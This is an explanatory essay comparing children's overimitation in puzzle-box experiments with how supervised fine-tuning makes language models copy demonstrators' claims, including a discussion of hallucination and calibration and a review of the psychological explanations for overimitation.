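# Overimitation in children and the copying of demonstrators' knowledge in supervised fine-tuning

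## Learning from demonstrations in children and in language models

Overimitation is copying demonstrated actions that the learner could see are unnecessary for reaching the goal. Psychologists know it mainly from experiments with children, and *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* dates its first appearance to around 14 months of age. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn partly by copying. At one stage of training, developers give the model written examples of good answers and adjust it until it reproduces them closely. Some of these examples state facts outside the model's existing knowledge, and several experiments link training on such facts to more false statements afterwards.

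Researchers studying overimitation in children often use a transparent box with a reward inside. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes one routine. The demonstrator (the person or model whose behavior the learner can copy) uses a probe to slide a bolt off a hole in the top of the box, then pushes the probe into the hole and taps it several times against a false ceiling. Neither step helps release the reward. The demonstrator then moves a door on the front and pulls the reward out with the probe's magnetic tip. A child who has watched this could go straight to the door, but many slide the bolt and tap the ceiling first.

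In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small open language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 3,500 answers written by crowd workers. They then asked it for a biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer born in 1991. The model described her as a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm in 1989, who had won the Swedish edition of *The Voice* and finished tenth at Eurovision. An automatic fact-check counted one true claim in the answer and 21 false ones. Nothing in the prose hints at these errors, since it is as fluent and specific as if the writer had looked her up.

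A single answer cannot show where an error came from, and this model evidently had little correct information about Jager before fine-tuning. But Becker and colleagues also trained the same starting model on an edited version of the same answers. They removed claims that the model could not recall and replaced some answers with refusals. The resulting model replied that it had insufficient information, a response called abstention. So the outcome depended on the demonstrations as well as on the gap in knowledge.

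### Imitation and emulation

*'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines imitation as the faithful and intentional copying of observed actions. It contrasts this with emulation, in which the observer produces the same result without necessarily copying the method. The child who ignores the bolt and opens the door is emulating. That child gets the same reward as the child who imitates, so an experimenter who recorded only success would see no difference between them.

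Copying spares the learner a lot of trial and error, but the learner has to filter what it copies. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* points out that some objects have hidden mechanisms, and that some demonstrators act inefficiently out of habit, by mistake, or because they have little experience with the object. When the mechanism is hidden, copying everything is reasonable, and Hoehl and colleagues do not count it as overimitation. The transparent box matters because it lets the learner see the mechanism.

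They also defend the awkward name "overimitation". Children who overimitate copy precisely what they saw, without adding anything. The "over" means that they copy more than the goal requires, which depends on the goal the observer assumes. The tapping is unnecessary if the goal is to get the reward out, but it may be necessary if the child thinks the adult wants to see the whole routine again.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

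A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any passage, but it is awkward to converse with. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) gives the example of typing a question into a base model. The model may answer it or may produce more questions, because both are plausible continuations in ordinary text.

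Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down. Developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good response, the demonstrations, and continue training on those pairs with the same next-token objective. Write *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the demonstrator's response, and *p*_t for the probability that the model, with its parameters set to θ, assigns to the token *y*_t when it has the prompt and all the demonstrator's earlier tokens before it. As *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains, the probability that the model produces the whole response is a product of one factor per token:

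$$P(\text{response}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and this sum is the SFT loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T)$$

Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "Maja Jager is a Danish archer", and treat each word as one token. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gives "Danish" a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9. SFT also pushes a demonstrated token's score up more strongly when the model gave that token a lower probability. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, note that the gradient on each token's raw score is the model's probability for that token minus the target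 probability. The target for a demonstrated token is 1, so the upward push is 0.1 on "is" and 0.98 on "Danish".

A token can be unexpected for quite different reasons. The model may lack the fact, or the demonstrator may have an unusual turn of phrase, or may simply have made a mistake. The loss contains no term that separates these cases. Xie and colleagues make the point by writing the target in a more general form:

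$$Q_t = \gamma_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\tilde{\pi}_t$$

The first part puts all its probability on the demonstrated token, the second spreads probability over plausible alternatives, and γ_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the demonstration gets at that position. Standard SFT is the special case in which γ_t equals 1 everywhere, so it treats every demonstrated token as the one correct continuation, whether the token belongs to a greeting, a bullet point, a confident "certainly" or a place of birth.

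This is why it is hard to pass on a way of answering without also passing on content. Becker and colleagues describe factual demonstrations as carrying two intertwined signals, one about how to answer and one about which claims to make. Practitioners often stress the first. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on later stages of training, sums up SFT as the stage that teaches form. That may be a fair description of what SFT does best, but SFT does not teach only form. The crowd-written answers that Becker and colleagues used contained an average of 18.5 separate claims each. About 62% of all claims depended on factual, procedural or structural knowledge, and in the study's recall test, the Qwen base model did not reliably recall the knowledge behind about a fifth of those.

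Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call this kind of training behavior cloning, an older term for learning to act by maximizing the likelihood of a demonstrator's recorded actions. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as behavior cloning on expert demonstrations, with the tokens as the actions. Some authors also use the term for one explanation of why SFT leads to false statements, but here it means only the training method.

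SFT is usually an early stage of training, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often follows it. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt but no answer to copy. It generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is loosely like emulation and SFT like imitation, since a score can reward a good result however the model reached it, while the SFT loss rewards only agreement with the demonstrator's text.

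### Who writes the demonstrations

The answers in the Jager case came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by crowd workers. Companies now also hire specialists. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), the San Francisco company Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train AI models, including lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) reports that journalists do this work too. Some of the work is sorting and labelling data rather than writing example answers, and the headcounts in the press do not separate these tasks.

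The demonstrator is increasingly another model rather than a human expert. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes collecting expert demonstrations by hand as costly and difficult to scale. One common substitute is to fine-tune a weaker model on successful solutions from a powerful one, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.1 at the time of the survey. Another is to fine-tune a model repeatedly on data it has produced itself.

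*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) applies the first method. It keeps the prompts of existing datasets, replaces the original answers with those of a teacher model, and trains students of several sizes on the result. It generates the teacher's answers once per dataset and reuses them for every student, which saves computation. However, the smallest student then has to reproduce the same claims as the largest, although it can probably support fewer of them.

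This mismatch can arise with any outside demonstrator. A doctor who writes an example answer about a rare disease does not know which of its details the base model has already learned. Goldberg makes the same point about copying from a stronger model, which has probably learned different facts than the learner has. He argues that SFT can therefore teach a model to make things up.

### Hallucination and calibration

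The false biography of Jager is usually called a hallucination, a word researchers use in two senses. In the broad sense, it means a false claim presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and gives the example of asking for Kalai's birthday. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

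*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrow sense, in which a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model that placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning and in Greece afterwards has hallucinated in both senses. The invented singer from Stockholm is a hallucination in the broad sense, but it is one in the narrow sense only if the base model could have described the real Jager, which seems unlikely.

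The narrow measure captures the loss of facts the model once had. It misses cases where the model has begun to guess freely about people it never had information on, a problem more familiar to many users. A remedy could therefore improve results on one measure but barely change them on the other. Below, "hallucination" has the broad sense unless otherwise noted.

Language models also hallucinate before SFT. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which the model could infer them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

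Their proof relies on calibration, the match between how confident a learner is and how often it is right. They give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and similarly for every other figure. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be wrong often. Someone who gives each of ten suspects a 10% chance of guilt may be perfectly calibrated and still have no idea who did it.

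Pretraining tends to produce a form of calibration as a by-product. Consider all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. If they turn up more often in the model's output than in real text, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the pretraining loss, and if they turn up less often, scaling them up would reduce it. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore show only a small gap between the two frequencies. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, fit this reasonably well, showing good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that later training can disturb this calibration, but the plots compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they are not direct evidence about SFT.

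A model can also sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. For example, it can give "Stockholm" only a modest probability, pick it because every alternative is less likely, and state it without hedging. Demonstrations directly shape this tone. A crowd worker who has just checked a birthplace has good reason to state it flatly, but SFT trains the model to write the same flat sentence whether or not the model has comparable grounds.

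### The question

Children and language models can both copy more than the teacher meant to pass on. At the puzzle box, the child copies an extra action and could have seen that it was useless. In SFT, the model may copy a claim, a level of confidence, or a general readiness to answer. The biography writer's facts were useful and possibly all correct, but the model lacked the knowledge behind them. It is therefore not obvious that the two cases are comparable, and whether they are depends a good deal on why children copy the useless steps.

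## What counts as overimitation, and how it is measured

Any explanation of why children copy useless steps has to account for experiments whose boxes, instructions and scoring differ, sometimes enough to change the result. Much of this work goes back to a puzzle box that Horner and Whiten (2005) used in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* to test whether learners copy less when they can see how something works. They expected that chimpanzees would copy less and thought that children might too.

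### The opaque box and the clear box

Horner and Whiten used two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Both worked like the puzzle box described earlier, with a bolted hole in the top that was a dead end and a door in the front that led to the reward. The demonstrator put a rod into the top hole and then used it to fetch the reward through the front door. With the clear box, anyone watching could see that the rod in the top hole never reached the tube holding the reward.

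The participants were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged 2 to 6, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 3 and 4 from two Scottish nurseries. Each watched three demonstrations before a first try and one more before each of two further tries, then went through the same routine with the other box. Half of them began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Horner and Whiten scored the share of all rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The medians, in percent, were:

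| | Opaque box first | ...then clear | Clear box first | ...then opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Children | 71 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied a good deal, then largely stopped when they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box ignored the top hole and mostly kept ignoring it with the opaque box. The children copied at about the same rate throughout. Hoehl and colleagues note that in later studies with this box, three of the demonstrator's four insertions went into the top hole, so an exact copy would score 75%, and the children's medians are all close to that.

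The children probably weren't just worse than the chimpanzees at seeing what mattered. Horner and Whiten gave the chimpanzees extra tests with rakes and barriers, which showed that the chimpanzees understood that a tool has to touch the reward. They did not repeat these tests with the children, but cite earlier work in which children of this age correctly predicted which changes to an apparatus would matter.

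A more serious worry is that the children thought copying was the point of the game. Children in a pilot study had said so, and were eager to show how well they could copy. So in the main experiment, the experimenter told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, said she would not be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera showed that the children still copied.

The study had no group of children who tried the box without a demonstration, so it cannot show how often children would poke a rod into the hole in play anyway. But play alone would not explain how closely the children copied the way the bolt was removed. The demonstrator pushed the bolt out for half of them and dragged it out for the other half, and the children nearly always used the method they had seen.

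### Training children to spot the useless step

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, the paper that named the behavior, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried to discourage children from copying. They first trained 63 children aged 3 to 5. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar transparent containers, usually adding a pointless step. For example, he tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he had needed to do and which were silly. He praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones, except on the last two containers, which he used to score how well the child had learned.

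The test followed immediately. The experimenter took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar but largely transparent object, again including a useless step. He reset the object out of sight, told the child to get the turtle out "however you want", and left. A separate group of 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the objects, which provided a baseline that Horner and Whiten lacked.

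Only a small minority of the baseline children worked the useless mechanisms. Lyons and colleagues compare the groups with odds ratios. The odds are the number of children who worked the useless mechanism divided by the number who did not, and the ratio is the odds with a demonstration divided by the odds without one. It was 147 for one object, 22 for the second and 5 for the third. Children who had picked out the silly actions perfectly in training were just as likely to overimitate as the others. A great deal of copying remained after the training, but since every child had it, we cannot tell from the experiment whether it reduced copying.

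Two follow-ups put more pressure on children not to copy. In one, the experimenter announced that the study was over and handed out a prize. Then, apparently in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Overimitation fell significantly for only one of the three objects, and even with that object the children worked the useless mechanism about four times as often as the baseline group. This result may not generalize. According to Hoehl and colleagues, McGuigan and Robertson (2015) also watched children of about this age after declaring an experiment over, and found that the children switched to the efficient method.

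In the other follow-up, the experimenter reminded 29 new children about the feather, warned them that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to leave such things out. They overimitated about as often as the first group. However, each child used only one of two objects, and with about 15 children per object, a fairly large drop could have gone undetected. Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan (2016), whose work Hoehl and colleagues review, did find an effect of instructions. Children copied least when they were told, after the demonstration, that some of the actions had been silly and that they should try not to do them.

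Lyons and colleagues also found that children overimitate less when the useless and useful actions are performed on separate objects. They built an object in two halves and performed the useless action on one half and the useful action on the other. For some children the halves were joined by a connector, and for others they stood apart. The odds of copying the useless action were about five times higher when the halves were joined. When they stood apart, children did not work the useless half detectably more than a baseline group did, though the sample was small. Lyons and colleagues interpret this as evidence that children mistake the useless step for a necessary one, but other researchers dispute that explanation.

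### Borderline cases

Hoehl and colleagues count copying as overimitation only if the action is perceivably unnecessary for the goal, so only the clear one of Horner and Whiten's two boxes tests for it. Many later studies nevertheless use wooden boxes. The experimenter taps or strokes the outside, assuming anyone can see that this will not open the lid. Hoehl and colleagues are wary of this assumption because touchscreens and voice commands have made it less obvious that a tap does nothing. They have a similar doubt about clear boxes, since a child who knows remote controls might suspect that moving a bolt on the outside affects something inside. Whether an action is perceivably unnecessary thus depends on what the child can work out as well as on whether the box is clear. Some researchers try to remove the doubt by keeping the reward in full view or by performing the useless action after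 the box is open.

Copying an inefficient method that works, such as opening a box with a stick when a finger would do, is not overimitation in this sense, because the stick does open the box. Hoehl and colleagues put it under the wider heading of faithful imitation. One of the objects in Lyons and colleagues' experiment shows the difference. The experimenter rotated its wire basket for no reason, sometimes by a handle that made the job needlessly hard. Of the children who saw him use that handle and went on to turn the basket, 78% chose an easier grip, so they copied the useless step but not the inefficient way of doing it. The two kinds of copying are probably still related, since Yu and Kushnir (2016) found that children's performance on one correlates with their performance on the other.

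The best-known case of selective copying in infants also falls outside the definition, because the copied action, though strange, produces the result. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her head. The infants tended not to copy the head touch when her hands were busy holding something, but were more inclined to copy it when her hands were free, as though she must have had a reason for using her head. Psychologists call this rational imitation. The selectivity may also be short-lived. Gellén and Buttelmann, in work that Hoehl and colleagues describe, gave the same task to children between 14 and 36 months and found that it disappeared during the second year. The older children copied the adult whether or not her hands were free.

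Hoehl and colleagues also exclude speech. Words are entirely conventional, so it is hard to say which part of an utterance a listener could recognize as unnecessary. Some researchers do call it overimitation when preschoolers adopt a demonstrator's peculiar pronunciation of a word. Excluding speech complicates any comparison with language models, which copy only text.

### Age, culture and other species

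Neither Horner and Whiten nor Lyons and colleagues found any effect of age within their narrow ranges, but over a wider range overimitation increases with age. On the clear version of Horner and Whiten's box, 23-month-olds copy almost none of the useless actions, so the starting ages of 14 or 18 months reported in the literature must depend a good deal on the task. Copying then rises steeply up to about age 3 and more slowly until 6, and adults copy nearly all of the useless actions. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) also found more overimitation in older preschoolers than in younger ones. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) say in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* that the adult result has had less attention than it deserves. It is less clear why adults should overimitate than why children should, since children have good reason to copy what they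 do not yet understand.

At least one study is an exception to the upward trend. Freier, Cooper and Mareschal (2015) added useless actions to familiar routines such as making a sandwich, and found that copying fell between the ages of 3 and 5. The younger children may have copied more because they had more trouble keeping track of what each step was for.

Adults also overimitate when they don't know they are being studied. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tested visitors to Edinburgh Zoo with a puzzle box disguised as a public exhibit. As a visitor approached, a confederate posing as another visitor retrieved the reward with a sequence that included useless actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched then copied every useless action.

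The evidence on culture is more mixed. *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition* (Nielsen and Tomaselli, 2010) compared 16 children from Brisbane with 16 from a remote Bushman community in South Africa. The demonstrator did something pointless, such as moving a stick in circles on top of a box, then opened the box with the stick, although a hand would have been enough. Children from both places copied at similar rates. Because the boxes were opaque, the children may not have been able to tell that the actions were pointless. A second experiment, with 62 children from Bushman communities, reduces that doubt, because those who had explored the boxes before seeing any demonstration copied the pointless actions just as often. *Where Culture Takes Hold* (Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison to Aboriginal Australian children.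 The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that across this whole series the hunter-gatherer children overimitated as often as the Brisbane children.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that all the non-Western groups studied until then had a long history of close contact with Western cultures. They instead studied Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu, in the Congo Basin. Aka children aged 4 to 7 overimitated far less than Ngandu children of the same age, and less than Aka adults. It is unclear how little the Aka children overimitated. Hoehl and colleagues describe almost no overimitation among them, whereas *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that all the groups were more likely than not to perform the useless actions. Berl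 and Hewlett calculated four scores, so the two reviews may be relying on different ones.

The difference Horner and Whiten found between children and apes has held up in later research. Science News' *When kids imitate others, they’re just being human* reports that Clay and Tennie (2017) tested 77 children aged 3 to 5 and 46 bonobos. A researcher made meaningless gestures over a small wooden box, such as twisting a wrist in the air, before opening it. The great majority of the children repeated the gestures before trying to open a box of their own, but none of the bonobos did. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that questions several supposed differences between humans and apes, also finds no evidence so far that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant to the goal.

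Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested 81 pet dogs with a ball in a lidded bucket. Each dog's caregiver got down on all fours, stepped into an unrelated open box, nosed the bucket open, and stepped into the box again. Some of the dogs had already practiced both actions, so they knew that stepping into the box produced nothing. Prior experience mainly changed when the dogs visited the box. The experienced dogs went there after going to the ball, while the inexperienced dogs tended to go there first. If dogs copied only because they were confused, the experienced dogs should have ignored the box.

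Whether this is the same behavior as in children is debatable. Mackie and Huber count a dog as overimitating if it engages with the irrelevant object, even if it doesn't reproduce the movement. This standard is loose, but studies of children often use a similar one.

### What the numbers depend on

Marin, Richert and Fong argued in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* (October 2026) that differences in method make it hard to draw general conclusions from this literature. Hoehl and colleagues had listed many of the same problems in 2019. Together, the reviews cast more doubt on how often overimitation happens than on whether it happens.

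Hoehl and colleagues suspect that the study setting raises rates of overimitation above those in daily life, because the child usually has an attractive new toy, a friendly adult nearby and no reason to hurry. Nielsen, Cucchiaro and Mohamedally (2012) found, for instance, that children passed useless actions along a chain of other children more faithfully when the actions were first shown in a playful context than in a serious one.

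The presence of an adult probably matters too. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and colleagues, 5-year-olds who were alone with the box often copied useless actions performed on it, but were less likely to copy a clap or a tap on the palm. In Clay and Tennie's study, the experimenter stayed in the room, and children readily copied gestures that barely involved the box. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hoehl and colleagues knew of just one study that had deliberately varied whether the demonstrator stayed, and its participants were 18 months old. The demonstrator's presence made a difference only if she had not addressed the infant during the demonstration.

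Neither problem can account for the behavior. Horner and Whiten left the children alone, as did Lyons and colleagues, and the visitors at Edinburgh Zoo did not know they were in an experiment.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Moraru and colleagues found that children copied more when the experimenter offered to show them "how to get the toy out" than when she offered to show them "one way" to do it. Marin and colleagues add that children ask questions and make comments during these tasks, and that researchers rarely report how the experimenter responded. Researchers also don't always make clear whether the child may keep the reward, so some children who seem to copy to please the adult may be copying to get the reward. Most demonstrators are unfamiliar adults, and studies with parents, teachers, puppets or robots have given mixed results.

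Marin and colleagues are fairly confident that letting children explore or get used to the apparatus does not eliminate overimitation. Showing them the efficient method first may reduce it more. Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) first showed 5-year-olds how to get the reward with the useful action alone, and the children then performed no useless actions. When a second adult added useless actions, a few children copied them, but the group as a whole performed them no more than children who had seen no demonstration.

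That study also shows why baselines matter. Children copied significantly more in one condition than in another, but the higher rate did not differ significantly from that of children who saw no demonstration. Schleihauf and colleagues therefore concluded that neither condition had reliably produced overimitation. Without the baseline, the difference between conditions would have looked like evidence of it. Levers and bolts are fun to play with, so a study needs a baseline to distinguish play from copying, or some other check, such as Horner and Whiten's two ways of removing the bolt.

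Scoring is perhaps the least visible problem. Suppose that the demonstrator puts a rod into the useless hole three times and into the useful hole once. Three children each use the useful hole once, but put the rod into the useless one once, three times and nine times. Four common ways of scoring treat them quite differently:

| Useless insertions by the child | Copied at all? | Share of insertions | Raw count | Count capped at the demonstrator's |
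|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | yes | 90% | 9 | 3 |

The yes-or-no score gives all three children the same result, although only the second copied exactly. With the raw count, one extreme case can dominate the average of a small group. *The direct perception hypothesis* (Froese and Leavens, 2014) mentions a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. Nielsen and colleagues, who use counts, look for outliers and exclude them. Most scores also don't measure the order of the actions or the exact way the child performs them. Marin and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because order and repetition are part of correctly performing many of the practices that overimitation is supposed to help pass on, such as prayer.

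Comparisons within a single study are fairly safe from this, since everyone faces the same box and is scored the same way. This applies to the contrast between children and chimpanzees, and to the lower rate in Aka children than in their Ngandu neighbors. The rise with age is also reasonably secure, because it appears across several different boxes. Comparisons of rates between studies are much weaker. For example, Mackie and Huber argue that dogs overimitate less often than humans, citing figures of 49% and 59% from two earlier dog studies against 70–80% for Horner and Whiten's children. The dog figures are the percentage of dogs that touched a dot or used a lever, but the figures for the children are median shares of rod insertions. A group of children who all copied the standard demonstration exactly would score 100% on the measure used for dogs and 75% on the one used for children.

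## Why children copy unnecessary actions

A child who copies an adult's tapping on the ceiling of a clear puzzle box may believe that the tapping helps to free the reward. Or the child may know that it does nothing, and tap to please the adult or because tapping seems to be part of the game. These cases can look identical on video, but only a child who believes the tapping helps has learned something false. This difference matters when comparing overimitation with language models that make false claims after fine-tuning. Psychologists have proposed five main explanations, and several can apply to the same child at once.

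### Mistaking the useless step for a necessary one

Lyons, Young and Keil proposed the causal explanation in 2007, and Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues developed it in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (2011). They argue that children who watch an adult deliberately operate an unfamiliar object may automatically encode all of the adult's actions as causally meaningful, giving more weight to the adult's evident purpose than to what they can see of the mechanism.

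A child surrounded by objects they don't understand has good reason to assume that an adult's purposeful actions are necessary. Adults rarely do pointless things to a container while opening it, so this assumption is usually right. On this view, overimitation is a rare mistake that appears mostly because experimenters stage pointless actions. This would also explain why warnings about "silly" actions had so little effect in the 2007 study, since a child who thinks a step is necessary won't consider it silly.

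If children respond to the adult's purpose, they should not copy accidents, and Hoehl and colleagues report that they don't copy useless actions the demonstrator marks as accidental. They should also stop copying when an action obviously cannot help get the reward, as they did when Lyons and colleagues separated the two halves of their object. A child who copied only to fit in would have little reason to care whether the halves touched. However, the children in the Lyons study were alone and had been told to leave out anything silly. In studies where the experimenter stays in the room, children do copy actions that never touch the box.

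Frick and colleagues found that children copied less when the demonstrator used one tool for the useless step and another for the useful one. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) followed this up and found more copying when a tool's usefulness could carry over from one step to the other, and after an earlier failure. One would expect both findings if children were unsure which step produced the result.

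Other evidence suggests that many children do not mistake the useless actions for necessary ones. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked 5-year-olds who had just watched a demonstration which actions they would perform and why. The children could explain the necessary action, but only about 10% gave a causal reason for the useless one, and the rest could give no reason. Hoehl and colleagues caution that children may hold causal beliefs that they cannot put into words. But Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins (2015) found that children also copy useless actions performed after the goal has been reached, and it is hard to see what a child could think such an action causes.

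In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton tried to use tasks that children could not misunderstand. They showed 94 children aged 5 to 8 how to do simple things with familiar objects, such as taking a toy duck out of a box, building a tower of blocks or folding a paper fan. Each demonstration included a useless action, such as tapping the lid of the box twice. The experimenter told the children what to achieve and asked them to do it as quickly as they could. Even so, 62% copied at least one useless action, and older children copied more.

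Afterwards the children rated the actions on a five-point scale, with a smartly dressed man at the sensible end and a clown at the silly end. They rated the useless actions sillier than the useful ones, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average depending on the object. Children who had copied an action rated it sillier than children who had not. That difference was only just significant, and the children gave their ratings after their turn, so finding that the tap had no effect may have made it seem sillier. Still, these results are hard to explain if the children believed the tap was necessary. Marsh and colleagues suggest that causal mistakes may matter more before age 5, the age range in which Lyons and colleagues found their evidence, and that social motives may matter more afterwards.

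### Copying to be like the demonstrator

*The Social Side of Imitation* (Over and Carpenter, 2013) ties copying to what the child wants from the situation, whereas an automatic process should work in much the same way whoever is in the room. A child who mainly wants to learn a skill, trusts their own judgment and feels little pressure will tend to copy selectively, while a child who wants to be like the adult will copy faithfully, useless steps included, because copying communicates "I am like you". People tend to like those who resemble them, and humans depend heavily on their groups, so being accepted is worth the second or two that a pointless tap takes.

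If this is right, children's copying should change with their relationship to the demonstrator even when the box stays the same. Over and Carpenter had earlier shown children videos in which a group of shapes excluded one of its members. These children then imitated an adult more faithfully than children who had seen a similar video without the exclusion.

Nielsen and Blank (2011) had 4- and 5-year-olds watch two adults open a box, one efficiently and one with unnecessary actions. One adult then left, and the other handed the child the box. Children performed the unnecessary actions when the adult who had demonstrated them stayed, and omitted them when that adult had left. Every child had seen both methods, so a gap in causal knowledge cannot explain the difference.

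Marsh and colleagues also found that the demonstrator's presence had a large effect. Children who watched a live demonstration copied an average of 2.9 out of 5 useless actions, while those who watched a video copied 1.2. The two groups differed somewhat in verbal and social ability, but the effect remained after adjusting for this. It could also be partly due to young children generally learning less from video, although earlier research suggests that this handicap fades by about age 3.

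Studies of autistic children offer another test, because many researchers think these children have less social motivation to imitate. Some studies found that autistic children overimitate less than other children, and others found no difference. According to Hoehl and colleagues, differences are more likely when the objects and actions are familiar. This fits the affiliation account fairly well, since children have little left to learn about familiar objects and only a social reason to copy.

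Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, looked for the link in infants. They tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months on three boxes, each with one useless action in the opening routine. In a separate test of social preference, each infant watched a video in which a woman and a humanoid robot held up identical plush animals. The real toys then appeared below the screen, as if the two were handing them over, and the researchers recorded which toy the infant reached for first.

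About 41% of the infants copied at least one useless action, but their copying was unrelated to their preference for the woman. This is weak evidence against the affiliation account, because the preference test may not have measured affiliation. The infants chose the woman's toy 51% of the time, no better than chance, and Dragon and Poulin-Dubois suspect that the robot's novelty attracted them. The infants also copied so little that a link would have been hard to detect. Finally, copying may depend on whether the child wants to affiliate with the particular demonstrator rather than on a general preference for humans.

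### Treating the routine as the right way

Children copy useless steps and also object when others leave them out. In the protest studies, a child learns a routine that includes a useless step, then watches a puppet skip it. Kenward (2012) found that preschoolers objected and tried to make the puppet do the routine properly. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found that children criticized the puppet, sometimes calling its action incorrect. In *Why do children overimitate?*, they concluded that the results favored a normative explanation over causal confusion.

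One explanation is that children see the useless step as part of how the thing is done. Suppose an adult taps a box, opens it and gets a reward. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) argue that children understand that opening the box produces the reward and tapping it does not, but that their view of the activity varies. If they think the point is to get the reward, any efficient method will do. If they think the activity is to tap the box, open it and then get the reward, a child who skips the tap has not done it properly, much as someone who carries a soccer ball into the goal by hand has not scored.

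A protest alone does not establish why children copy the tapping, because a child who wrongly believed that tapping opens the box might also correct a puppet that forgot to tap. But children sometimes protest even after the puppet has opened the box, when a warning could no longer help it. They also protest more when the experimenter has presented the routine as a conventional activity, for instance by naming it, than when the experimenter has presented it as a way to get a result.

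Children's protests are also hard to explain by affiliation alone. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who only wants to be like the adult has no reason to care what a puppet does. An affiliation account would have to add that the child thinks the adult wants everyone to perform the routine her way, and that the child feels responsible for making sure they do. A child who thinks this way is already treating the routine as a norm. Group membership still matters, though, because according to Over and Carpenter, children protest when members of their own group break a convention but not when outsiders do.

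Children readily infer norms from what they see. Butler and colleagues (2015) cite evidence that after merely watching someone use an object in a particular way, children protest when it is used differently, even if no one has taught them or told them how it ought to be used. But children also weigh the norm against other obligations. Keupp and colleagues (2016) found that when the useless action led to the loss of something valuable belonging to the experimenter, children copied it less and were less critical of a puppet that left it out.

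The ritual account, a version of the normative account, holds that people look for a cultural reason for an action when they can find no physical one. Contrary to the causal account, it predicts that people should copy an action more faithfully when it plainly achieves nothing. Watson-Jones and colleagues (2014) tested this by varying whether the objects ended up where they had started, and found that preschoolers copied more faithfully when the routine changed nothing. Children also copy more faithfully after seeing several people do the same thing in the same way, another typical feature of rituals.

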